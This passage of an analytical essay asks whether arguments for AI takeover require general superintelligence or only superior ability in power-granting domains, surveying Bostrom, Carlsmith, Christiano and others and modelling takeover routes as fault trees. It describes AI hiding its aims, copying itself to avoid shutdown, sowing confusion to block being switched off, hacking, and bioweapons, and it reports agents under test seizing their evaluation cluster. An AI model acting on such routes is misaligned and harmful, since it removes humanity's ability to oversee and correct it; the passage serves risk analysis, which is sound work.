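# Whether AI takeover arguments need general superhumanity or only decisive advantages in key domains

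## What a takeover argument claims and what a ceiling objection denies

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth and humans cannot regain control. In 1951, before the field had its name, Alan Turing asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. He wrote that even if people kept the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, the species ought to feel greatly humbled. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the idea of an artificial superintelligence back at least that far. Researchers have since turned the worry into arguments with explicit premises, and critics often reply that no machine will surpass humans in general intelligence. How much this reply weakens the arguments depends on how much ability they require and on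 exactly what the critic denies.

### What counts as a takeover

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defined takeover in the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, which 80,000 Hours republished. In a takeover, he said, AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" as humans do now. He said that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

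This definition concerns who holds control and whether humans could recover it. It doesn't specify how intelligent or capable the systems must be to take control, and it doesn't require extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he would still call the outcome a takeover, and the end of human self-determination, if everyone survived. A dictator who seized a country with obedient AI would fall outside the definition, because the goals would be the dictator's. AI systems able to take over would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination.

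Christiano put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI the fastest and easiest way they can. He hopes the chance will be much lower in practice, and he said any such number expresses a subjective opinion. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Claims about the limits of AI, if true and relevant, are reasons to revise estimates like these.

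### How strong a word "superintelligence" is

The modern definition descends from one by the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones. That step relies only on the machine's skill at designing machines, so it would also hold for a machine that surpassed everyone at that but was mediocre at history or diplomacy.

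*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and most later writers start from this definition. "Greatly" means that a narrow lead is not enough. "Virtually all" makes the requirement nearly universal, so a modest number of exceptions can disqualify a system. Suppose an AI system far outperforms humans in sixty out of a hundred cognitive domains, including computer hacking, weapons research, military planning and political persuasion. In the other forty, which include writing novels and comforting the bereaved, it is no better than an ordinary person. The system is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but most people would still find it worrying.

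In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also reserve the term for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. They expressly exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because each is superhuman in a single domain. They also observe that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count even as human-level AI by their definition. When AI reaches broad human-level ability, it will therefore also have many superhuman abilities.

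Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, goes further and drops the "virtually". He grades performance within a domain on a ladder:

- subhuman: worse than most humans;
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others;
- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time;
- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin;
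- optimal: impossible to improve on.

Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a system that performs at one of the top two levels of his scale in every cognitive domain. One of these levels is "optimal", which he includes because in games like noughts and crosses, perfect play guarantees only a draw and no intellect can do better.

Chess engines show how hard it is to meet so strict a standard even in one domain. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* presents a locked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human player can tell that the game is a draw. Stockfish, among the strongest engines in existence, rates White as clearly winning because it relies more on deep search than on long-term judgement, and it corrects the rating only once someone plays the moves out. Humans still lose to engines of this class, so an engine can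 be good enough to win without being better than humans at every chess question.

Christiano sees a similar gap in the case of takeover. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have a mix of abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

### The second species argument

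One of the clearest statements of the case for takeover risk comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species, he begins, because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. If people build AIs that are better at this and do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, defends the claim that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all four of the following:

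1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned with human ones: the AIs will aim at outcomes that are undesirable by human standards.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Premise 2 is about the AIs in premise 1, premise 3 is about the goals in premise 2, and premise 4 is about what would follow if such AIs existed. Ngo took each premise as conditional on the ones before it, and was most confident in premise 1, followed by 4, 3 and 2. People who doubt that machines will surpass humans are therefore disputing the premise he thought most likely to be true.

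Ngo words premise 1 in three ways that differ in meaning. In the list of premises, he glosses "much more intelligent than humans" as "superintelligent", which most readers take in Bostrom's broad sense. In his conclusion, he explains it as being much better than humans at using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world, which describes how a system thinks and doesn't depend on a count of domains. In the paragraph that introduces the argument, he says that AIs will become more capable than humans at the types of tasks by which humans maintain and exert control. This last wording is the narrowest. It would hold for the imaginary system with sixty domains out of a hundred, provided that the sixty covered those tasks.

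Premise 4 also seems to use only the narrow wording. Ngo expects AIs to gain control through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination, depending on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how people constrain them in deployment, and how well humans cooperate. He does not mention skill at writing novels. Other authors have deliberately kept the capability requirement low. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, requires only that AI systems outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power.

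### What a ceiling objection denies

A ceiling objection is a claim that AI ability cannot, or will not, rise above some level, either in general or in a given domain. Someone who says "cannot" must explain why it is impossible in principle, using physics, mathematics or the nature of minds. Someone who says "will not" is making a forecast, for instance that money, chips or training data will run out first, and a forecast, unlike a theorem, can turn out to be wrong.

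Either way, the person raising the objection denies premise 1 or some part of it. A critic could also reject the takeover argument without disputing the level of ability, by arguing that AI systems will have no goals of their own (denying premise 2), that developers will succeed in giving them good ones (denying premise 3), or that a brilliant machine would still lack the money, allies and physical means to take control (denying premise 4).

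A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) objects to premise 1 on the grounds that human intelligence is not itself "general". On this view, evolution fitted human minds to the particular task of being human, and body size, diet, predators, the size of kin groups and even the strength of gravity all shaped them. If so, intelligence is not a single scale on which machines first reach the human or "general" level and then pass it.

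Nobody in the debate thinks that AI ability is unlimited. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and computational complexity limit what any system can do. Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the view that AI threatens human survival, agrees, but adds that a supernova's heat is also finite and a standard flame-retardant suit would still not protect someone who walked into one. A ceiling on AI ability weakens a takeover argument only if it is low, and judging that requires knowing where the ceiling lies, in which domains, and relative to whom.

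### Compared with which humans

A claim that AI is "better than humans" must specify which humans. For takeover, the relevant comparisons are with an average person, the best individual, the best organisation, and people who use AI. A single chess engine can illustrate all four comparisons.

A chess engine's results against champions are much better evidence of its strength than its wins against novices, whom a strong schoolchild would also beat. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest grandmasters in the world, after starting two pawns down. A team of grandmasters conferring over each move would probably do better than Nakamura did alone, because they would catch some of the blunders that one tired player makes. But they would have to play much better than he did to match an engine that can beat him from two pawns down.

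Suppose the champion now has a copy of the same engine. The champion can at least match the opposing engine by playing the moves the copy recommends, and may do better by overruling the copy in a locked position like the one Stockfish misjudges. The opposing engine therefore loses its advantage, although its ability is unchanged. This assumes that the copy advises the champion honestly, which is disputable when humans defend themselves with AI systems that might share the attackers' goals.

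Published definitions compare AI with different groups of people. Good used the cleverest individual. Genewein and colleagues use the median person to define human-level AI, but a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and should need at most a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because the standard would otherwise rise as human tools improved. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task.

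Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, makes the comparison adjustable. He rates a system by the time *t* that human experts would need to match it. On most cognitive tasks, a "one-hour AGI" beats most experts who are given an hour. He extends this to groups with a (*t*, *n*)-AGI, which beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. When he thinks about superintelligence, he typically has in mind a system that beats all 8 billion people working together for a year. In person-years of labour, this is on the order of ten thousand times the DeepMind bar. A critic could consistently accept that AI will reach DeepMind's standard and deny that it will ever reach Ngo's.

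### Three effects an objection can have

To defeat the argument, an objection must rule out every version of premise 1 strong enough to support the conclusion, including the narrow version about control. A proof that no machine can ever carry out more than one step of a plan without a human's help would do this, because a system that depends on human consent at every step cannot hold control against human wishes.

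A ceiling objection may instead make the conclusion less likely. Good evidence that AI will never out-negotiate skilled human diplomats would rule out some ways of gaining power but leave others, such as breaking into computer systems, unaffected. The risk of takeover would fall by an amount that depends on how much of it had depended on diplomacy.

A ceiling objection may also reject only the word "superintelligence". A system that outperforms every human hacker, strategist and weapons designer but cannot write a good novel may well fall short of Bostrom's definition. That does not change the probability of takeover. In their review *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini write that the case for worrying about power-seeking AI does not rely on a unified notion of general intelligence. What matters is high capability at various tasks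 that are useful for gaining power, and they suggest "supercapability" as a more apt label.

A recent US government order shows that AI systems can be relabelled "Super Intelligence" without any change in their abilities. President Trump signed the order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints, on 29 September 2026. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies were still using the old term in December.

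## How much ability the published arguments assume

Bales and colleagues prefer the term "supercapability" to "superintelligence". It means high ability at tasks that help a system gain power, but it does not specify which tasks or how much ability. Writers who think a takeover is possible have answered these questions differently. Some describe general superhumanity, meaning that a system is better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Others require superiority only in certain key domains, where it brings power.

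### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains, but the takeover story he tells in the same book runs on six abilities, which he calls cognitive superpowers:

- intelligence amplification: improving AI systems, including itself;
- strategising: forecasting, setting priorities and planning towards distant goals against intelligent opponents;
- social manipulation: understanding people well enough to persuade and recruit them;
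- hacking: finding and exploiting flaws in computer security;
- technology research: designing new technologies, including weapons and surveillance systems;
- economic productivity: doing intellectual work that earns money, which then buys influence and hardware.

Bostrom's six superpowers are far fewer than the "virtually all" domains in his definition of superintelligence, though each is broad. For example, a machine that can recruit generals and bankers has to know a good deal about armies and banks. Bostrom suspected that building a machine with even one of the superpowers would be as hard as building human-level intelligence in general. If he was right, nobody will build a machine with superhuman persuasion that doesn't also have many of the other abilities, and the difference between his list and his definition matters little in practice. Current models are some evidence against him,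 because they are superhuman in many respects but still fall short of human breadth.

In Bostrom's story, programmers first build a "seed AI" that can improve only with their help. It becomes better at AI design than they are, begins to improve itself, and uses that one superpower to acquire the other five. It then hides its aims while it gathers resources, and acts openly once it is strong enough to win. The machine is already a superintelligence in the full sense when this secret phase begins, but it became one through its skill at AI research. The story would therefore be much weaker if self-improvement had to stall early, but not if machines always remained poor composers.

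Bostrom also considered a specialised engineering AI that is superb at technology research but has no other skills. It could matter enormously if mastering one field, such as the design of molecular machines, were enough to produce overwhelmingly superior technology. The researcher Kaj Sotala calls this kind of ability a crucial capability. But an AI with no skill at planning would not take over by itself, and the power would belong to whoever gave it instructions.

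*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how states could gain dominance in a similar way. AI might give a state a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's critical infrastructure, or a new generation of drones, and so let it subdue opponents who still have a working nuclear deterrent. AI might also undermine the deterrent itself, through sensors that reveal where nuclear submarines are or missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Each of these advances requires achievement in only one or two fields. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence much as Bostrom does, and they think it matters militarily because it would speed up all later military innovation. General ability would thus make finding a decisive weapon more likely, but the weapon would work just as well if a narrower system had designed it.

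### Carlsmith's lower threshold

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues from six premises, each conditional on those before it. First, by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems of a certain kind at a feasible cost. Second, they will have strong incentives to do so. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive anyway. Fourth, some systems of this second type will be deployed, seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. Sixth, this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

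The explicit requirements on ability are all in the first premise. The systems must have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when someone performs them at an advanced level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military and political strategy.
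- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their models are good enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans.

Of the properties Carlsmith describes, only advanced capability requires superhuman performance. Strategic awareness only requires a system to answer, about as well as people can, questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. Carlsmith counts the Go program AlphaGo as an agentic planner, but it lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. The abilities can also be spread across many smaller systems, which can qualify together if they almost fully automate the tasks in question.

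Carlsmith wanted to identify systems whose power-seeking people would have to take seriously. He writes that such systems need not be superintelligent, human-level or artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loosely used term for machines with roughly human breadth). The sixty-domain system described earlier would easily pass his test for advanced capability, and a system with a much shorter list of domains might pass too.

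### Necessary and sufficient thresholds

In a footnote, Carlsmith says that his threshold leans towards being "necessary" for danger rather than "sufficient". Every dangerous system passes a necessary threshold, but some harmless ones may pass it too. For example, a system could pass Carlsmith's test by outperforming the best humans at materials science and political advertising, being able to plan, and understanding what power is useful for. If it knew little about computer security and ran on one company's machines, the company could probably still switch it off.

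Carlsmith has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists. One difficulty he mentions is that the tasks that bring power change with society and technology. For instance, great skill at hacking would have brought almost no power in 1930.

A critic can rule out takeover by showing that AI will stay below a necessary threshold of ability. Showing that it will stay below a sufficient threshold isn't enough, because weaker systems might also be dangerous. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is at most a sufficient threshold, so even if no machine will ever be superintelligent, it doesn't follow that no machine can take over.

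Carlsmith sets a low capability threshold, which makes his first premise easier to believe. But the claim that power-seeking would grow until it disempowered everyone becomes harder to believe, because some of the systems that meet the threshold are not very formidable. He tells readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities. A critic who expects AI to be superhuman in only some domains can accept his first premise and argue that such systems would never disempower everyone.

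He has some sympathy with stricter standards. His favourite of the more precise thresholds is the level of automation at which unaided machines perform roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is close to general superhumanity. He also concedes that the background picture, in which humans dominate other species through intelligence, may require fuller automation of human thought than his threshold does, but he does not think the threats he describes require it.

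Even Carlsmith's threshold may not be necessary. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so a very large population of cooperating AIs might seize power even if each were no more able than a human, as in a scenario described by Holden Karnofsky. They add that people might hand power over voluntarily, for example if armies gave AI systems control of drones because the systems flew them well.

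The first premise of the philosopher Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024) is that it is practically possible to build, by 2100, AI systems capable of disempowering humanity. He supports it with the speed of recent progress and the level AI has already reached. Dung defines the ability by its result and names no tasks, so his threshold is both necessary and sufficient, or nearly so. But this also makes it uninformative, because nobody could check whether a particular system meets it without a separate account of which abilities would be enough. To defeat the premise with a ceiling objection, a critic would have to show that no combination of abilities below the ceiling could disempower humanity, while a defender needs only one combination that could.

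### Better than the best groups of humans

Carlsmith compares AI with the best humans, which most naturally means individuals. But states and companies hold most of the power in the world, and they can do things that no individual can. The 2025 post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* therefore proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. This requires the skills of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, including predicting what people and organisations will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and making multi-year plans that survive changing circumstances.

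The author thinks existential risk from AI agents will not arrive before agents with human-level strategic ability do, and will probably arrive soon after. In Carlsmith's terms, this is a claim about a necessary threshold. The handover of drones that Bales and colleagues describe is a possible counterexample.

The argument does not require an AI system to outperform humans at every task. In one published example, a system that is worse than humans at physically solving a Rubik's Cube can still pay or persuade a human to solve one. The same reasoning applies to many of the gaps that ceiling objections identify, because an agent that lacks an ability can often get someone who has it to do the work. Such a gap protects humans only if they are unwilling to fill it or the agent has no way to ask.

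The post also separates skill at AI research from skill at strategy, which Bostrom's story combines. A system that improved itself very quickly inside a laboratory would learn about people almost entirely from records rather than from dealing with them. The author thinks it is possible in principle but implausible that such a system would fail to reach superhuman strategic ability with realistic resources. If it did fail, it might have Bostrom's first superpower but never acquire social manipulation.

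One reader objected in the comments that if the best human groups also become more capable by using AI, AI might never overtake them, however powerful it became. The author accepted that humans could in principle stay ahead this way but did not count on it, because AI systems could adopt most of the same aids. The exceptions would be improvements to human beings themselves, such as brain-computer interfaces.

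Another reader imagined a small agent on a laptop with hardly any money. It could be unaligned and unrestricted without humanity having lost. The author replied that the definition excludes this agent, because a strategically superhuman agent must have the resources to act on the scale of the most capable human groups. By the same rule, an agent sealed inside a perfect simulation has no strategic power. The reader was still not convinced that the threshold marked a point of no return, because even the most capable human groups are not very powerful without large resources. The reader did accept that a superior strategist with $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

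The reply about the laptop saves the definition but changes what it measures. The definition now covers an agent's situation as well as its skill, so "AI will never be strategically superhuman" could be true because machines are poor strategists or because people limit brilliant ones' money and access. Only a limit on skill would be a ceiling objection, since the restrictions can end when someone changes a policy.

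### Expecting general superhumanity without relying on it

Some of the most pessimistic authors predict general superhumanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They use "superintelligence" to mean a mind that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. Their thesis is conditional and does not cover the case where nobody can build such a mind.

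The book's fictional scenario assumes less ability than its thesis does. In it, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, obtains money and human helpers, and arranges the release of a biological weapon, all before it becomes a superintelligence. If AI could never become generally superhuman, the thesis would never apply and the end of the story could not happen, but most of the events that put Sable in a winning position still could. The story is weak evidence that such a plan would work, but it shows that the authors think a machine could become very dangerous before it met their definition of superintelligence.

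In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano made a similar forecast and gave a more specific account of how AI might win. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said in the second lecture that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, billions of AI systems could be running in four years, each better than any human at every task and much faster at thinking. He told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and that the risk of takeover within the year was more like 10% than 1%.

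80,000 Hours lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as particular advantages an AI could use to take over. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reported that an AI resisting a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government took dramatic action to shut AI down, the AI could create confusion, leaving ordinary people unsure whether AI had caused the problem or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI.

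Confusing people in this way takes less ability than convincing them of a particular view. The AI would only have to keep enough people uncertain for long enough that a shutdown lost support. Human propagandists have often done this, so a proof that machines can't become much more persuasive than the best humans would not refute this part of the account.

Christiano expects general superhumanity, but his account of how AI could take over does not depend on it. If AI remained worse than people at a third of all cognitive tasks, his forecast would be wrong. Whether he should also lower his estimate of the risk would depend on which tasks those were. General superhumanity would still make an AI victory more likely, because it would leave humans no field in which to organise a defence. If people kept a clear lead in computer security, for example, they could protect the systems they would need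 to shut the AI down.

In the interview with Patel, Christiano also used a threshold like Dung's. He said it was urgent to find out whether "AI that could overthrow the government" was three, six or twelve months away, a remark that thezvi (2026) highlights in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. This threshold compares AI with an organisation that has police, an army and public support, without specifying how many subjects the AI has mastered.

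Christiano's main real-world example involves systems that were not superintelligent. While OpenAI was testing a group of AI agents, they took over the computing cluster that was running their evaluation, an episode known as the Hugging Face hack. 80,000 Hours reports his view that it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were in what the agents wanted, since they did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. But a test cluster is a much easier target than a state, so the episode is weak evidence of how much ability a larger attempt would take. Christiano thinks that humanity could struggle to recover from a similar incident with a far more advanced model. thezvi calls this a crux that many people will not believe, and notes several ways such an incident could end well, such as the AI getting its reward and then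 losing interest in further control.

### A reply that does need generality

One argument relies on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence at its decisive step. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses the popular view that humanity would pass several checkpoints at which it could still prevent disaster. On this view, people could decline to build a superintelligence. If they did build one, it would depend on them for energy and chips until someone had fully automated the economy. It would also need access to weapons of mass destruction, and people could switch it off. Eric Schmidt, later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off.

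Swoboda and colleagues reply that relying on any checkpoint after the machine exists means underestimating it. They infer from Bostrom's definition that a superintelligence would excel at planning, persuasion and manipulation. It could make money on financial markets, shape public opinion with fake videos and hack into military networks without waiting for anyone to grant it access. It would foresee an attempt to shut it down and would already have copied itself to many places or become so embedded in power grids and banks that turning it off would cause widespread disruption.

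The checkpoints are different kinds of obstacle, and the definition implies that AI has the ability to overcome all of them. That inference fails if AI's ability has a ceiling in even one key domain. Suppose that AI becomes a superb hacker but never a better persuader than an ordinary salesman. It might still break into a weapons system or steal money to pay for electricity, but it would have more trouble keeping the staff of a power station at work once they understood whom they were working for. Swoboda and colleagues could then no longer rely on the definition, and would have to show for each checkpoint that the remaining abilities were enough. They might succeed, since several of their examples need only hacking or financial skill.

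They doubt the earliest checkpoint, the decision not to build a dangerous system at all, for different reasons. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for looking inside them can give plausible but misleading explanations. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down risks, and no laboratory joined when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023. None of these reasons depends on how broad the AI's abilities are. If a system can be dangerous without being a superintelligence, this checkpoint is even harder to use, because people watching for a superintelligence may not recognise the system they ought to stop.

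The requirements compare as follows.

| Author | Abilities required | Comparator | Is generality essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Six superpowers; skill at AI research can bring the other five | Humans, and any rivals with conflicting goals | Not at the start; the machine acquires it by improving itself |
| Carlsmith | Some set of tasks that bring power, with planning and strategic awareness | The best humans; ordinary human level for strategic awareness | No |
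| Dung | Whatever is enough to disempower humanity | Humanity as a whole | No |
| *Not all capabilities will be created equal* | Prediction, social skill and long-range planning, with the resources to use them | The best groups of humans, including groups that use AI | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost every mental task in the thesis; fewer in the scenario | Every human | Yes for the thesis, no for most of the scenario |
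| Christiano | Hacking, politics and persuasion, control of drones and robots, new weapons | The best humans, and governments | No, though he expects it |
| Swoboda and colleagues | Virtually all domains, in the reply about later checkpoints | Humans, as in Bostrom's definition | Yes, for that reply |

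## When a limit in one domain blocks every route to takeover

A ceiling on persuasion would do little to stop an AI that relied on hacking and weapons design. A ceiling rules out takeover altogether only if it blocks every route, where a route is a combination of abilities and resources that would be enough for an AI to take over. How much a route has to contain depends on how large an advantage over humanity the AI needs.

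### How large the advantage must be

A successful route to takeover gives the AI what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. How large a lead this requires depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner has to be safe from later attacks.

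Readers of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued about whether the United States had a decisive advantage in 1945. One thought it could have dominated the world by dropping its few atomic bombs on Soviet cities and building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it and might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. If so, even being the only country with the atomic bomb did not give the United States a decisive advantage.

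The same readers discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One thought this requirement was too strict, because a team that could defeat the main armies, or steal wealth faster than the world created it, would not need to out-produce everyone. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. He also thought that AI seemed better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments were therefore more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs.

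In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala proposed a lower threshold than decisive strategic advantage, called major strategic advantage. An AI has a major strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to put humanity at risk of a catastrophe, meaning serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An AI that destroyed itself while wrecking civilisation would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

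An AI might well attempt a takeover before it could win. Sotala imagines two systems that could each dominate the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so either might strike early with a poor chance of success. A failed attempt could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the disorder could make the next system harder to contain. A limit that keeps AI from gaining a decisive advantage therefore rules out takeover but may not make this kind of catastrophe any less likely.

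### Crucial capabilities

Sotala argues that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have the cognitive abilities needed to take over the world. An AI with only those abilities could also take over, even if nobody would call it a superintelligence. His chapter concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as crucial capabilities, and he expects there are others. These capabilities could appear at any point between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence.

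This answers a common criticism, made in the Taipei Times commentary, that intelligence is not a single scale. The AI only has to be ahead on the dimensions that matter for gaining power.

It is harder to say how far ahead an AI would need to be. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary of the chapter, notes that how skilled an AI must be at biological warfare to pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself against biological attack. If AI stops improving at designing pathogens slightly above the level of the best human laboratories, that may be more than enough in a world with poor disease surveillance and slow vaccine production, but far too little in one that can detect a new pathogen in days and vaccinate everyone within weeks. A critic who relies on such a limit therefore has to address defences as well.

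Sometimes the necessary level of capability is only human. A person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war because they have access to the weapons.

### The test

A limit on AI ability defeats the takeover argument only if every route to takeover requires something the limit rules out. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) similarly argues that it is not enough for defenders to block one pathway when any of several would suffice.

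Engineers usually analyse problems of this form, such as how a power station or an aircraft might fail, by drawing a fault tree, a diagram with the failure at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate does so if any of them occurs. Ruijters and Stoelinga survey the method in *Fault Tree Analysis* and illustrate it with a computer that has one power supply, one bus to connect its parts, two processors and three memory units. The computer can lose one processor and one memory unit without harm, but it fails if it loses the bus, the power supply, both processors or any two memory units. A failure counts only while someone is using the computer.

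A cut set is a set of events that is enough to cause the failure, such as the bus breaking while the machine is in use. A path set is a set of events whose absence guarantees that the system does not fail. The failures of the bus, the power supply, one processor and two memory units form a path set, because the computer works if those parts all work. The single event "the machine is in use" is also a path set, because every cut set includes it. A machine that nobody is using cannot fail in the relevant sense, whatever breaks.

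For takeover, a route is a cut set. To defeat the argument, a critic needs a path set, meaning some group of abilities or resources that AI will lack and without which no route works. Suppose that there are exactly four routes:

| Route | What it combines | If AI's persuasion is capped | If AI's planning is capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hacking and coordination | Open | Open |
| B | Research and production | Open | Open |
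| C | Persuasion and planning | Closed | Closed |
| D | Coordination, planning and production | Open | Closed |

A cap on persuasion closes one route, and a cap on planning closes two. Routes A, B and C share no required abilities, so a critic needs at least three caps to close every route, and some sets of three are not enough. Caps on hacking, research and persuasion, the three abilities people discuss most, would close A, B and C but would not refute the argument. Route D would remain open, because an AI could still coordinate many copies of itself, plan, and produce goods or weapons.

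The result changes if every route also needs planning. Planning would then be a shared requirement, like the computer being in use, and a low enough limit on it would block all four routes at once. Every route plausibly does need planning, because human opponents would react to an attempted takeover and the AI would have to allow for their reactions. How well AI systems plan over long periods is an empirical question.

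An argument about a shared requirement may also cover routes that nobody has thought of, which closing every route on a list would leave open. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that a fault tree contains only the faults that the analyst judged realistic. This warning applies more strongly to AI because, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), writers have rarely set out step by step how present systems could become a catastrophic threat.

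A published fault tree shows how this can go wrong. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, join six conditions with AND gates:

- it is possible to reach superintelligence through AI that improves itself;
- someone builds an AI that can do so;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it does not make its own goals safe;
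- nothing deters it from acting on them.

If the first condition is false, the catastrophe at the top of this tree cannot happen. But Barrett and Baum chose to model only catastrophes that begin with self-improvement. A proof that self-improvement must stall would rule out every path in their tree, but it would not rule out, for example, a takeover by a very large number of cooperating systems of roughly human ability.

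*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) describes three routes to takeover. In the first, something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists and only a narrow barrier of authorisation protects it. In the second, everything the AI needs is digital, so it can learn and gain access quickly. In the third, the AI has to invent new physical technology. Luuk argues that physical experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is. If he is right, an AI could not gain supremacy through new inventions within a couple of weeks. This limit would block only the fast version of the third route, since an AI that could keep experimenting for years without interference might still succeed.

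He also proposes the formula IKC + KC + C for an agent's impact, where I is intelligence, K is practical knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the agent can actually carry out. The middle term omits I because someone with a good recipe and the right equipment does not need to be clever. The last term contains only C because someone with enough authority can do great damage without knowledge or intelligence. Intelligence appears in one term, knowledge in two and control in all three, so by the route test, every route requires control and a cap on intelligence is the weakest of the three caps.

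The formula is a schematic summary, and Luuk supports it with plausibility arguments. Control differs from planning in that people decide how much of it to give an AI, and Luuk counts hacking and coercion as ways for an agent to increase it. So a lack of control protects people only as long as the AI cannot use its other abilities to gain more.

### Illustrative numbers

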